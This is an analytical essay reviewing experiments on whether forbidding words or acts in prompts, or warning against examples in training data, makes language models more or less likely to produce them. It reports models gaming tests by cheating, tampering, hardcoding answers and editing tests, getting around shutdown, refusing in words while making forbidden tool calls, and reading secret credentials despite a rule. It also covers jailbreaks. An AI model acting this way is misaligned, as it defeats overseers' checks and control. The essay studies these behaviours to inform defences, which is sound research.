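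Candussio and colleagues removed the forbidden words from the prompt. Instead, they identified the pattern of internal activity that each word produced in Gemma and pushed the model away from those patterns as it wrote. With this method, 56% of the descriptions followed the rules of Taboo, compared with 34% with no intervention and 91% when the prompt simply listed the forbidden words. If naming the words had been the main problem, this method should have worked better than listing them.

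A more reliable method is to make the forbidden words impossible to produce. At each step, a program can set the probability of any forbidden token to zero. With this method, 98.5% of Gemma's descriptions followed the rules, and almost all the rest failed because they gave away the word to be guessed. But the method can block too much. One card forbade the Italian phrase "per la miseria", and because the phrase contains the everyday words for "for" and "the", the program blocked 2,171 tokens. A second version avoided this by checking each word after the model finished it and backing up if it matched the list. With this version, 96.4% of descriptions followed the rules.

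Blocking may also produce better descriptions than a ban in the prompt. People guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking and from 23% of those written under a ban. Candussio and colleagues suspect that a model obeying a list of banned words becomes overcautious and vague. But the percentages are consistent with 16 correct guesses out of 42 and 15 out of 64, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

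An output filter checks the finished answer and, if it contains the word, rejects it and has the model try again. Rana recommends filters for critical uses without testing them, but the violation rates allow a rough estimate of how well they would work. If every answer to a high-pressure prompt had a 44% chance of containing the word, three attempts would all fail about 9% of the time. But the chance differs greatly between prompts, and for some the model might use the forbidden word on every attempt. The filter would still keep the word from the user, but the user would get no answer.

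Filters and blocking need a list of words, so they work poorly for topics. A chatbot can discuss a rival company at length without naming it. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained a model to avoid whatever subject its instructions ruled out. Each of their artificial conversations included an answer, a critique of it and a revised answer, and they trained the model to prefer the revised answer to the original. Afterward, their 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 avoided forbidden subjects significantly better than the standard chat version, and as well as GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time.

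Their instructions also included a subject to discuss instead, much as Wegner and colleagues gave some students a red Volkswagen to think about. A substitute makes the task easier than a ban alone, and it is simple to add to a prompt. "Do not recommend Hotel A; recommend Hotel B" still mentions Hotel A, but it should also make Hotel B a more likely answer.

### What developers advise

Developers who write about prompts sometimes claim much more than these results support. tianpan.co's *When Your Forbidden List Becomes a Recipe* (2026) warns that banning a phrase amounts to requesting similar phrases, "sometimes 3% of the time, sometimes more". A rate of 3% would show that the ban had backfired only if the phrase appeared less often without it. 16x Eval, a company that also publishes advice on prompts, recommends positive wording by analogy with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant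 and can't stop thinking of one. It justifies the analogy by saying that neural networks resemble human brains and learn from human language.

The advice to leave words out makes most sense for precautionary bans on things the model has hardly ever done. Such a ban has little to prevent, and it adds a new word to every prompt. Cho's quiz chatbot praised students more after receiving a list of forbidden praise. It might be an example if it had rarely used those phrases before, but Cho doesn't report how often it used them.

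Banning a word is more likely to work when the model already uses it often, but how likely the model is to use it also depends on the conversation. OpenAI told Codex not to talk about goblins because its models had developed a habit of doing so. Most requests for help with code give the model no reason to mention goblins, though, and in those conversations the ban is more likely to backfire.

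## Does forbidding conduct in a system prompt make it more likely?

When researchers run the same task with and without a rule against some act, the rule nearly always makes the act rarer, often by half or more. Many models still sometimes break the rule. The few results that look like backfires each have another plausible explanation.

### The same task with and without a rule

The largest comparison concerns cheating on computer-security puzzles, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string called the flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 of these puzzles. The models could cheat by looking up a published solution online or by searching the test's own files for the flag.

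The researchers ran every puzzle with three system prompts. The first had no rule about cheating. The second had a plain rule against searching the internet for solutions or reading the flag from configuration files or other parts of the test. The third had a severe rule, which began with "CRITICAL" and included a notice that the evaluation was monitored, a list of prohibited actions and a threat of automatic failure.

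| System prompt | Attempts at puzzles | Tried to cheat | Cheated by web search | Cheated by probing files | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 506 | 33.0% | 161 | 15 | 26.1% |
| Plain rule | 483 | 18.6% | 76 | 29 | 36.0% |
| Severe rule | 506 | 8.5% | 25 | 20 | 34.4% |

The plain-rule row leaves out one model, which ended most of its sessions almost at once. Some attempts involved both kinds of cheating.

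Both rules reduced cheating on average. Under the severe rule, 19 of the 22 models cheated less than with no rule, and the other three cheated just as often. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated the most with no rule, on 65% of the puzzles, but did not cheat at all under the severe rule. Models also solved more puzzles honestly with a rule, presumably because some models that would otherwise have looked up the answer could find it themselves.

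Reactance predicts that the severe rule should have done worse than the plain one, but it did better. However, besides being more forcefully worded, the severe rule made clear that a flag found by cheating would count as a failure, so a model that believed this had nothing to gain from cheating.

Penalties don't always work this way on people. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which fining parents for late daycare pickups led to more of them, because parents treated the fine as payment for permission to be late. The severe rule differs from the fine because a model that cheated would lose everything it had cheated to get, whereas parents who paid still got the extra time.

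Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested requests for data that an assistant should not open, such as patient records and passwords. They gave six models simulated tools for fields such as medicine, finance and law. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its rules. One system prompt added a safety paragraph that included the sentence "Do not access sensitive personal data without explicit permission." Another told the models to call their tools proactively. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call, based on about 750 conversations for each figure:

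| Model | No added paragraph | Safety paragraph | "Use your tools" paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The safety paragraph reduced forbidden calls in all six models, but this may be partly because it made them less likely to use tools at all. DeepSeek's rate of forbidden calls fell by 17 percentage points overall, but only from 86% to 81% in conversations where it used any tool.

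In some runs, software blocked the forbidden calls and returned a denial, so the models discovered the block only by attempting a call. They attempted these calls about as often as when nothing blocked them, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. The written rule, in contrast, did change what the models tried to do.

A single short sentence can also greatly reduce the forbidden behavior. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapts a test by the research group Palisade, in which a model has to beat a chess program much stronger than itself and can open the files that run the game. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 72% of runs, but in 12% when the prompt ended with "Please don't cheat".

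More specific bans helped less. The rate was 25% with "Please don't modify the board" and 16% with a request not to manipulate the environment. The first request names a particular way to cheat, so its weaker result fits the idea that naming an act suggests it. But it also doesn't forbid other ways to cheat, such as replacing the chess program, which could also explain the result.

These results extend beyond puzzles and games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, including customer service and sales. In one setting, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Telling models not to exploit specific features of a task substantially reduced such exploitation but did not eliminate it.

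### Rules that models break anyway

Although o3 mostly obeyed "Please don't cheat" at chess, it ignored the instruction in another task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found that o3 cheated when asked to speed up a program that trains a model. Instead of making the training faster, o3 could copy a finished model already on the computer.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested a simplified version of this task. o3 proposed to cheat in 98% of runs with no rule and in almost all runs with most of the rules. It did so less often when asked not to "cheat or bypass the actual task, for example by copying reference solution". Asking it to do the task properly and not just copy the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) hardly helped.

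*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent rerun of the full task, in which o3 cheated in all ten runs. METR had tried several changes to the prompt, and none helped much. These results show failures to comply. They could hardly have shown that the instructions made cheating more likely, because o3 already cheated in 98–100% of runs.

Instructions to allow shutdown have had equally uneven results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Asking them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown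 priority over "literally any other instruction".

Grok 4's improvement suggests that the failure came partly from a conflict between two instructions, since the researchers had also told the models to finish the problems. A rule that doesn't state its priority leaves the model to decide which instruction matters more.

A rule can also fail because it forbids too little. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written requirements, so a model could pass only by cheating. Every version of the prompt included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", so the experiment has no baseline without a prohibition and cannot show whether the prohibition backfired. It does show how much the rest of the prompt matters.

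In one set of 103 tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with the two loosest prompts. They had no tools for editing files, so they presumably cheated in ways the rule did not mention, such as writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor their code to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time.

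In larger software projects, where models could edit the tests, strict wording reduced cheating less. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% and 55%, respectively. When Claude models cheated in these projects, they mostly did so by modifying the tests, which every prompt forbade.

Giving the models an alternative to cheating was more effective for some of them. When Zhong and colleagues let models end an impossible task by asking for human help, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though much less for Claude Opus 4.1. This option gives models something else to do, just as the white-bear experiment gave people a red Volkswagen to think about instead, but it also means the models no longer have to pass the test.

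Some models follow a rule in their replies but break it in their actions. Even with the safety paragraph, Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 conversations in which a model refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment by Shin in which Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to follow a procedure and never followed it. A researcher who checks only a model's replies can therefore wrongly conclude that a rule worked.

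### Results that look like backfires

One of the 21 models tested with the plain rule against cheating appears to have cheated much more often because of it. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 of the 23 puzzles with no rule and on 16 with the plain rule. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each puzzle only once under each prompt and estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance. The difference here is nine, but one increase that large among 21 models is not very surprising, and it was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The model's sessions were also unusually long under the plain rule. It did not cheat at all under the severe rule.

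The way the models cheated also changed with the rule. They probed the test's files in 15 of 506 attempts (3%) with no rule, 29 of 483 (6%) with the plain rule, and 4% with the severe rule. The plain rule mentioned configuration files and environment variables as places not to look. Cheating by web search, which had been common, became much rarer. Rana found a similar pattern with banned words, where bans reduced the use of likely words and occasionally introduced unlikely ones.

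The rule may have given the models the idea of looking in these files. Or models that could no longer search the web may have looked for another way to get the flag, which is the explanation Kouremetis and colleagues favor. Much of the increase comes from two Google models, which probed files in 2 attempts with no rule and 12 with the plain rule. Without them, the totals are 13 with no rule and 17 with each rule.

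A prompt that forbids web searches but doesn't mention files would help separate the two explanations. If models are only looking for another route, they should probe files as often with this prompt as with the full rule. If the full rule gives them the idea, they should probe files less often with this prompt. The researchers could also add a neutral mention of files, such as "This test stores its settings in configuration files."

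In an appendix, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* notes that codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, hacked more, especially when the prompt asked it not to cheat or asked it to allow shutdown. This could mean that the requests backfired and the model hacked more than it did without them, or only that it hacked more than other models. The hacking often consisted of inspecting files rather than preventing a shutdown.

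The clearest reversal in these experiments followed a command rather than a prohibition. DeepSeek V3.2 made fewer tool calls when its system prompt told it to always call the relevant tools first. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per conversation to 1.8, and the share of conversations with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. This is what reactance would look like in a model, but Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the drop, and the other five models used their tools more. If DeepSeek generally resisted pressure, it should also have opened more forbidden data after the safety paragraph, but it opened less.

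### What other agents do

If prohibitions backfire by implying that rule-breaking is common, information about what others do should influence models. Several experiments suggest that it does, but none tests whether a model infers from a prohibition alone that many others break it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, which sometimes included a cheat. They copied the cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected or left it unlabeled. After seeing an accepted cheat, they were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record.

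The labels work somewhat like the smiling and frowning faces on the electricity notes, but here disapproval did not stop most agents from copying a rejected cheat. One likely reason is that the record contained working code they could copy, whereas a sign saying that many visitors have stolen wood doesn't help anyone steal it.

A message from a peer is a purer test because it can describe conduct without giving the agent the means to do it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned agents to a chat in which another agent either endorsed cheating on faulty tests or stayed silent. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that received the endorsement described cheating as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent peer. One agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning the team wrote the expected answers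 directly into its code.

This shows that agents used the message to justify cheating. It is less clear whether the message made more of them cheat. The percentages are based on 278 cheating agents that had received the message and 264 that had not. If about as many agents received the message as did not, it barely increased the number that cheated and mainly changed how they explained their cheating.

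Models may also respond to being watched. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to agree with a group more often when voting was public. Making a vote public doesn't make the group's answers better evidence, so the models were not treating the majority only as a source of information. They could be reproducing how people behave in public, as described in their training text.

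None of these experiments compares "Do not do X" with "Other agents often do X. Do not do it." The security puzzles would suit this comparison well, because models look up solutions often enough for a change in either direction to be visible. A researcher could use four system prompts:

| Added to the system prompt | What it conveys |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No message |
| "Do not look up solutions online." | Prohibition |
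| "Other agents often look up solutions online." | Descriptive norm |
| "Other agents often look up solutions online. Do not do this." | Both |

As in the earlier example of deleting failing tests, the advertising view predicts more cheating with the fourth prompt than with the second. With about 500 attempts per prompt and a cheating rate near the plain rule's 18.6%, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 26% but would probably miss a rise to 21%. In practice it would need more attempts, because attempts by the same model are not independent.

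### What a rule implies about the setting

A rule can also affect how a model interprets its situation. In the text that models learn from, people usually make rules for a reason. A system prompt that forbids an assistant to threaten the staff may therefore suggest that the assistant is inclined to threaten them, or that it is in a story where it eventually will. If so, the riskiest rules forbid acts that nothing else in the prompt suggests, because those rules change the model's interpretation the most.

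The same process can make a rule more effective. In the chess test, o3 tampered with the game in 76% of runs when told to win at all costs and in 72% without that instruction, so it already behaved much as if only winning mattered. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* raises the possibility that extensive training on automatically scored tasks produces this default. For such a model, "Please don't cheat" indicates a different kind of task, one where how it wins also matters.

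A model can also infer that enforcing a rule is someone else's job. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's conversations, Claude recognized a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it, but then tried to read four sets of secret credentials, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls blocked the attempt in that run, but other runs had no such controls. In an exploratory keyword count, 222 of Claude's 254 violations followed the general pattern of acknowledging a risk and acting anyway.

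Telling agents that they are being monitored can also make forbidden conduct more likely. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* instructed agents not to post about their own task in the chat. Among those told that the chat was monitored, 6.3% did so anyway, compared with 3.2% of the others. DeepSeek accounted for most of the posts in both groups. If the 1,260 agents were divided evenly among the seven models and two conditions, the published percentages imply that, among the other six models, about 16 agents told about the monitoring posted, compared with one agent who was not told.

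The instruction was the same in both groups, so the prohibition itself did not cause this difference. Mentioning the monitoring may have drawn attention to the chat, or it may have implied that somebody was there to read a report. The severe rule in the security puzzles also announced monitoring, but cheating fell under it. The two results suggest that the effect of announcing monitoring depends on which act is forbidden, because being watched is a reason not to cheat but can be a reason to post a message.

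A researcher could test whether the implied setting matters by forbidding the same act in two ways. "Company policy forbids all software to read customer records" presents the rule as routine, while "This assistant must not read customer records" could suggest that this assistant in particular might read them. Since both name and forbid the same act, more violations after the second would be evidence that what it implies about the assistant matters.

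### Rules with reasons

Giving the reason for a rule leaves a model less to guess about what the rule is for, how far it extends, and whether it still applies when it gets in the way of the task. For example, a programmer who knows that tests are meant to catch wrong code can see that writing code that recognizes the tests defeats their purpose, even if the only written rule is not to modify the tests.

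The shutdown experiments provide some evidence for this. According to Thorstad, when researchers at Google DeepMind told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, resistance disappeared in all three leading models tested. That reason isn't reassuring, so it seems unlikely to have worked by making shutdown more appealing.

The reason may have worked by making the instruction clearer. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that the model could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. From either addition, a model can infer that its developers really want the shutdown and that the unfinished problems no longer matter. Because both additions eliminated resistance, the experiment cannot show whether a reason has any effect beyond making the instruction clearer.

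A reason can also weaken a rule by suggesting when it doesn't apply. Suppose a developer forbids a model to open patient records and explains that the rule keeps unauthorized people from seeing them. If the model believes the software already checks permissions, it could conclude that opening the records is harmless. Claude's reasoning about access controls took much the same form. Whether a reason helps therefore depends on whether the model understands its situation well enough to apply it. A useful experiment would compare the rule alone, the rule with a reason, and the rule with a clarification as long as the reason, and include some cases where the rule's wording applies but its purpose doesn't.

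### The goblin rule

OpenAI used a system prompt to tell a model not to talk about goblins, in order to suppress a habit the model had acquired in training. This rule concerns words more than conduct. It is a small part of a prompt of about 3,500 words, according to Daniel Vaughan's *The Goblin Incident* (2026), which also collects OpenAI's figures on the habit.

The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of the traffic. The reward for the personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. But goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples generated without the Nerdy prompt, so removing the personality would not have stopped models that had already learned to mention goblins from doing so.

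These figures describe ChatGPT before the rule, so they cannot show whether it worked. Running Codex with and without the rule could show this, but it might take many runs, because the low rate outside the Nerdy personality suggests that goblins would be rare in coding sessions even without the rule. If goblins appeared in one coding answer per thousand without the rule and two per thousand with it, a researcher would need about 23,500 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

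## Do warnings in training data teach what they warn against?

A warning in training data has lasting effects, unlike a rule in a system prompt. Suppose a programming tutorial shows an insecure login function under the comment "DO NOT USE". A student who reads the tutorial learns what to avoid, but a language model trained on it learns to predict all of its text, including the insecure function.

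Fine-tuning a model on insecure code presented with warnings can make it write insecure code far more often, but in the main experiment, the model wrote the warnings too. It is much less clear whether the model also writes more insecure code when it gives no warning. In other experiments, models trained on labeled bad text produced much less bad text than models trained on the same text without labels.

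Enkhbayar (2025) argues in *Learning from Negative Examples* that models learn "what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there", and that developers should therefore assume that an example of what not to do will teach a model to do it.

### The argument from the loss

Pretraining and most fine-tuning work by reducing a number called the loss. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

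$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. To see what training does at one position, let z_v be the raw score from which the model computes the probability of token v. The loss at position t changes with this score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_v} = p(v \mid x_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = x_t]$$

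where the last term is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The rate is negative only for the token that came next, so training raises that token's score and lowers the rest. If the model gave the next token of the insecure function a probability of 0.1, the rate is −0.9. It is −0.9 whether the comment above the function reads "DO NOT USE" or "Recommended". Nothing in the formula changes sign because the tutorial's author disapproved.

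But training raises the probability of the tutorial's insecure function given the text before it, which includes a warning. A user who asks for a login function usually includes no warning, so the code they get depends on the probability of insecure code without one. A model with separate parameters for the two situations could raise the first probability without changing the second. Real models use largely the same parameters for both, so raising the first can also raise the second somewhat.

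Other training text can limit how much a model learns to produce the insecure code that warnings describe. If the data also include many secure login functions without warnings, a model that ignores warnings will predict both the secure and insecure functions badly. Using the warnings to tell them apart lowers the loss, so training favors it. The warning has to come before the function because each prediction depends only on earlier text. If a tutorial shows the function first and warns against it afterward, the model can't use the warning to predict the function.

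A model can also produce insecure code without any leak, by writing the warning itself and then continuing as the tutorial did. For a request x, the total probability of insecure code is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(w \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, w) + [1 - p(w \mid x)]\,p(y \mid x, \text{no } w)$$

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) uses a sum of this kind to describe a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit without source labels. The model has to infer the source from the text so far, and a few sentences that sound like Reddit can make it write like Reddit. In the same way, a request that resembles the warned-against examples could lead a model to write a warning and then the code that usually follows one.

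### The insecure-code experiment

Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on five kinds of data. The first presented insecure code as correct, and the second wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Another described security flaws in prose without showing code. A fourth mentioned flaws only indirectly, for instance in stories about hacking, and the last contained only secure code. To imitate ordinary fine-tuning, Enkhbayar mixed clean code into every set. The models then answered requests for database queries, file operations and authentication:

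| Fine-tuning data | Insecure outputs | Equivalent out of 30 | Outputs with a warning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 5 | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 25 | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 23 | 100% |
| Prose about flaws, without code | 33.3% | 10 | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 7 | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 3 | 0% |

Each model probably produced 30 outputs, because all six rates of insecure code correspond to whole numbers out of 30, although the 12% in the last column doesn't fit that number. If the number was 30, the warning-framed data clearly backfired. Insecure code became 60 percentage points more common than in the original model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 80 points. The interval covers only chance variation between outputs, and repeating the fine-tuning could give somewhat different rates.

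The experiment was too small to show that warnings made no difference. Fisher's exact test found no significant difference between the rates of insecure outputs with warnings (76.7%) and without them (83.3%), and Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection. But with 30 outputs from each model, the data are consistent with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 14-point increase. Warnings could have prevented nearly a third of the insecure outputs without the test detecting it. About 120 outputs from each model would narrow the margin to 10 points either way.

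The comparison also lacks a neutral condition. One condition presents insecure code as correct, which amounts to recommending it, and the other warns against it. The difference between them therefore combines the effect of removing a recommendation with the effect of adding a warning. A neutral condition could show the same code under a comment such as "Example 14".

The prose condition is closer to an ordinary prohibition because it names and condemns the flaws without demonstrating them. Its rate of 33.3% is twice the original model's, but if each model produced 30 outputs, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four. So the strong evidence of harm comes only from data that contained working examples of the code.

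### A model that writes warnings

Every output of the warning-trained model included the "DO NOT USE" label. In the equation for the total probability, p(w | x) was therefore 1, and the result becomes

$$0.767 = 1 \times 0.767 + 0 \times p(y \mid x, \text{no } w)$$

Only the last probability would reveal a leak, but the experiment produced no outputs from which to estimate it. It could be 80%, or it could be lower than before the fine-tuning.

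The model may have learned to answer requests with examples of bad code, marked as bad. This doesn't help a programmer who wanted a working login function, but it is less dangerous than unlabeled insecure code. A filter that searched for "DO NOT USE" would have caught every case. However, in the equivalent of seven outputs out of 30, the model put a warning on code that did not have the flaw.

This failure also differs from forgetting the "not". The Israeli students who read that Tom was not adventurous sometimes remembered only "adventurous", whereas the warning-trained model reproduced the negative label every time, along with what the label was supposed to rule out.

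A simple follow-up would be to stop the model from writing the warning label and count the insecure outputs again. If the rate stayed near 77%, the model would have learned to write insecure code even without a warning. If it fell to around 10%, the model would have learned to write insecure code mainly alongside warnings, and the high rate would come from its habit of writing them.

Enkhbayar looked for an explanation inside another small model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features. One feature associated with running code had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar infers that the model doesn't distinguish describing a flaw from committing it. But the code is insecure with or without the warning, so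 a feature that tracks insecure code should be active in both cases, even in a model that makes this distinction. Such a model would also need a feature that is active only with the warning, so finding no such feature would be better evidence for the inference.

Attempts to correct the habit with system prompts are hard to interpret. Enkhbayar tried 15 and reports that instructions to write secure code, or to act as a security expert, had no effect. A prompt saying that security doesn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%, and one warning that the model's training might be compromised lowered it to 0%. But the warning-trained model had written insecure code 76.7% of the time, and the paper does not explain why these tests start from 7%. At that rate, there was almost no insecure code for a safety instruction to prevent. With 30 outputs, the fall from 7% to 0% would be a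 change of only two outputs.

Switching off four features while the model generated code left the rate at 88%, a starting point different from the other two. Fine-tuning with the features switched off brought the rate to 0% but modestly reduced general coding ability. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign that the association lies deep in the parameters. That may be right, but the remedies can't be ranked unless the three rates come from comparable tests.

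### Text that training penalizes

In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether a model can produce text that it has seen only in examples it was supposed to avoid. The practical worry was that if developers penalize an AI system for exploiting a bug, it may memorize the bug in order to avoid it and later use that knowledge elsewhere.

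Roger trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, on passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then penalized 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", using a method that trains a model to prefer one text to another. Finally, the model learned to write 95% of these passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalty after "regular" continued. It was never trained to write the other 5%.

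After "reverse", those remaining passwords nevertheless became slightly more likely than chance. At the peak, the average probability of each correct token was about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% (1 in 26) expected from guessing. Over 16 tokens, this makes the whole password about seven times as likely, though its probability is still below one in a billion trillion. The effect appeared consistently over eight training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

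The effect also depended on a special setup. It disappeared without the two context words, or when Roger did not freeze half of the network's layers during the penalty stage. It occurred only in some models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the penalized passwords were missing from the final lessons. After "regular", where the penalty applied, the passwords became extremely unlikely, as intended. The experiment shows that a penalty can leave a model with usable information about what the penalty forbids, but further training on closely related examples was needed to bring that information out.

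Roger expected a more ordinary problem when developers train a model on bad text labeled as bad. A model too weak to take the label into account would simply learn to imitate the text. If so, labels should work better as models improve, and the small models in these experiments would be a hard test of labeling.

### Labels that separate good text from bad

Yet labels worked well in a model smaller than Roger's. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In one test, they used a classifier to score each sentence for offensive content and put a "good" or "bad" marker before 99% of the sentences. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker and set the probability of both markers to zero, so that it could not write the "bad" marker and follow it with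 a bad sentence.

The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, where the score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage is offensive. A model trained on the same text without markers scored 0.0141, about 13 times as high. But when another model searched for prompts that would draw out offensive replies, the scores kept rising through all ten rounds of the search, although the model with markers remained much harder to get offensive replies from.

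A more useful test for backfire is to compare the model trained with markers to one trained without the worst text. Korbak and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring documents and trained a model on the rest, and it produced more offensive text than the model trained on everything with markers. Removal also worked less well than markers at preventing the output of personal information, such as email addresses, but better at preventing violations of a coding style guide. The comparison somewhat favors the markers, because they applied to single sentences, while the filter scored whole documents and could leave an offensive sentence in an otherwise acceptable one. Still, the labeled bad text did not do the harm that the argument from the training loss would suggest.

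Korbak and colleagues' experiment differs from the insecure-code experiment mainly in how the researchers generated the text. They blocked the "bad" marker, which set its probability, p(w | x), to zero, and measured how much bad text the model produces when it cannot write the marker first. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the model could write its own warning and always did.

The training also differed. Korbak and colleagues marked good sentences as well as bad ones, so the model constantly had to use the markers to predict what came next. They also used the markers from the beginning of training. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with this approach, 0.0018 when they added the markers only for the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they added them only for the last tenth. Enkhbayar added the warnings by fine-tuning a finished model, which may have given it less opportunity to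 learn what they meant.

Labels can be written reviews instead of artificial markers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own solutions to math problems, one correct and one incorrect per problem, with a review placed before each solution. Another model wrote the reviews, which included praise such as "concise and coherent reasoning" and criticism such as "Incoherent and incomplete".

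On a set of 500 math problems, the trained model got 68.5% right when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with criticism. The original model scored 63.8%, so learning from criticized mistakes did not stop the model from improving. A version trained only on correct solutions scored 69.2%, which suggests that including the mistakes did little or no harm. The training data with criticized mistakes closely resemble warning-framed data, since each bad solution follows a plain-English statement that it is bad.

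But Luo and colleagues did not report what happens when the prompt contains no review, and they left the use of an empty review to future work. Most users' prompts contain no review. A developer can add praise to every prompt automatically, but this works only if the training data used reviews systematically. Security tutorials on the web don't label their good examples as good, so a model has to treat the absence of a warning as the sign that code is acceptable.

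One method marks only the bad text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on data with a special tag inserted at random places in unsafe passages, but never in safe ones. The tag made up 5% of the text in the unsafe passages. As a model generated an answer, a program checked how likely each possible continuation was to lead to the tag and discarded the half most likely to do so.

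After fine-tuning on school math problems, which often weakens a model's safety training, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests when the tag was used in pretraining and about 30% when it was added only in fine-tuning. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of early tagging, because the 8% model also seems to have had other changes to its pretraining data, which by themselves had lowered compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%. The fall from 20% to 8% is a fairer estimate of the combined effect of the tag and the alarm. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved with the tags but without the alarm, the situation most like ordinary warnings.

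Castillo and colleagues move the labels out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives descriptions of which features the coming passage should and should not have through a separate channel. The model can read this channel while it writes, but its text cannot change it. This gave stronger control than prompts did in comparable open models, and the control held up better against prompts designed to defeat it. When nobody sets the channel, however, the model predicts the features from what it has written so far, so it still has to infer what kind of text should follow an unlabeled request.

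### Keeping the bad text out of the loss

Labels also leave the model able to produce the bad text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that methods like Korbak's first teach a model to generate such text and then suppress it, so an attacker who controls the label can bring it back. The math model illustrates the danger. It scored 17.1% after criticism, so a few words in the prompt were enough to make it solve problems badly.

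Their alternative changes the loss. Each token gets a weight m_t, which is 0 for tokens in a risky passage and 1 for all others:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the tutorial, the insecure function would have weight 0, and the warning and explanation would have weight 1. Training would no longer reward the model for predicting the function. The function would still be part of the input, and the model would have to interpret it to predict a later sentence such as "This lets an attacker log in without a password". In a second version, the loss penalizes the model for giving risky tokens a high probability.

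Wang and colleagues tested both versions on invented authors, whose biographies a model with 1 billion parameters was supposed to learn without repeating their names:

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names left out of the loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
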